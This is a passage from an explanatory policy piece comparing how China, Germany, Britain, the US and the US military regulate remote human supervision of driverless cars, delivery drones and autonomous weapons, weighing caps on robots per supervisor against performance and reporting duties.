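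### Driverless cars in China, Germany and Britain

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidance in December 2023 that lets fully driverless taxis operate with remote safety staff instead of someone on board, if the city government agrees. It requires at least one remote staff member for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026 would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. If the rule counted only the roughly 1,600 cars likely to be moving at any time, Waymo would still have needed more than 500.

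Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, sets no ratio. It requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres from a distance. This person has to:

- assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue by itself, and approve it if appropriate;
- deactivate the vehicle immediately when it signals that this is necessary;
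- evaluate the vehicle's reports about its own condition and take any safety measures required;
- contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition.

Most of these duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal, so the law allows supervision by exception. The law also requires the vehicle to block any manoeuvre that would endanger people and to reach a minimal risk condition by itself if it loses its connection.

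Even without a set ratio, the duty to contact passengers immediately limits how many vehicles one person can supervise. If 100 cars stopped together, as in Wuhan, and each call took a minute, ten supervisors would need ten minutes to reach everyone. To reach them all immediately, a company would need more staff or a way to speak to many passengers at once.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the company a broader duty. When nobody in the car is responsible for driving, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The operator could therefore find it hard to excuse a missed problem by pointing out that the car never requested help. The Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

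### Answering emergency services

During the San Francisco blackout, a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line to Waymo's emergency hotline. A California law passed in 2024 addresses this kind of failure. Since July 2026, it has required companies to provide a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice link in each car, so that a firefighter beside the car can speak to remote staff. Draft regulations from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave companies 30 seconds to answer emergency officials' calls.

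Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that marks an area to avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the area or stay out of it. Software can send that instruction to the whole fleet at once, so the work hardly grows with the number of cars. Remote staff are still needed for cars that cannot follow the instruction, for example because a fire engine blocks the way out.

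These duties protect emergency crews but don't limit how long the cars wait for help. A company could meet them by moving agents from answering the cars' requests to answering the telephones, which would leave more cars stopped in the road.

### Asking companies for their data

The United States has no federal limit on latency in remote assistance, and companies set their own. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he had urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate companies' use of remote assistants. The companies had refused to tell him how often their staff intervene.

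Markey also announced plans for a law that would set standards for latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote assistants. He did not mention a limit on the number of cars per assistant. The reporting requirements could be more useful than the latency standard, because a company could meet a strict latency limit and still leave a car waiting ten minutes for a free assistant.

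China took more drastic action after the Wuhan stoppage. In April 2026, it suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Companies could not expand or start new tests. The stopped cars were Baidu's, but the suspension also applied to its competitors Pony AI and WeRide.

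A suspension gives a government leverage to demand information and changes, and the government can impose one before it knows what caused the failure. But a suspension comes after the failure, and it penalises companies regardless of how well they supervise their cars. It also does not help the cars already on the road, which still depend on the same staff and connections.

### Armed systems

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not limit how many weapons one person may direct. The appropriate level can depend on the mission, so a commander with five drones might fail to comply in one operation even if a commander with 100 might comply in another.

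The directive is more specific about the interface, which trained operators must be able to understand readily. It must also show them the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The directive does not specify whether the operator of a swarm needs the status of every drone or only of the group, and a group display can hide a single faulty drone.

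### Caps compared with performance duties

A cap on robots per person is easy to check because an inspector can count the people on duty and the robots in use. But the result depends on which people and robots count. Waymo's ratio falls by almost half if parked cars are excluded, and drone ratios also fall if observers and backup staff are included.

A cap's larger weakness is that it ignores how much help each robot needs. Suppose one supervisor has three cars that each need two minutes of help every ten minutes, and another has 40 cars that each need two minutes every ten hours. The first supervisor is busy 60% of the time and the second about 13%, but a cap of three cars allows the first arrangement and bans the second. The cap also gives companies less reason to improve their software, because a car that rarely needs help requires as many staff as one that often does.

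A low cap on cars per person guarantees some spare capacity for when many cars need help at once, an advantage that average workload does not show. If a blackout made every car request help at the same time and each answer took 30 seconds, staff with three cars each could answer them all in a minute and a half. With 43 cars each, they would need more than 21 minutes. However, the company has to pay for the spare capacity every day, and it is no use if the connection has failed.

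A performance duty, such as the one in the Part 108 proposal, avoids treating all robots alike. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, favours this approach for drones because operators can choose any technology that meets the safety standard. However, a duty to supervise safely has little effect unless someone checks the supervision before an accident. *Beyond Line of Sight* also warns that routine flights without enough inspectors or enforcement powers could undermine public confidence.

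Under the Part 108 proposal, operators would record the time and duration of each flight and the staff assigned to it, so the FAA could work out how many drones each coordinator had at any moment. Operators would also report lost communications, loss of control and unplanned landings. But the FAA's summary of these records does not include how long drones waited for help or how often a coordinator missed a problem, so the regulator could not see how well each coordinator was coping.

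More data is missing for robotaxis. Companies may have good reasons to keep some figures, such as the number of requests, from competitors, but they could share these figures confidentially with a regulator. Without them, NHTSA could not tell whether a high ratio of vehicles to staff reflects good software or understaffing.

The FAA's exemptions for delivery companies combine the two approaches. Each company has a limit on drones per pilot that inspectors can check, and it can raise the limit by showing that its pilots cope with more. This takes more of the regulator's time than setting a single cap for every company. The evidence can also go out of date, because a software update may change how often drones need help.

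An approved number also helps the supervisor refuse extra drones. A pilot with a limit of 16 can refuse a seventeenth by pointing to the limit. If the rule says only that an employer must assign no more drones than a coordinator can "safely" manage, the coordinator has to argue about what "safely" means, possibly in the middle of a busy shift.
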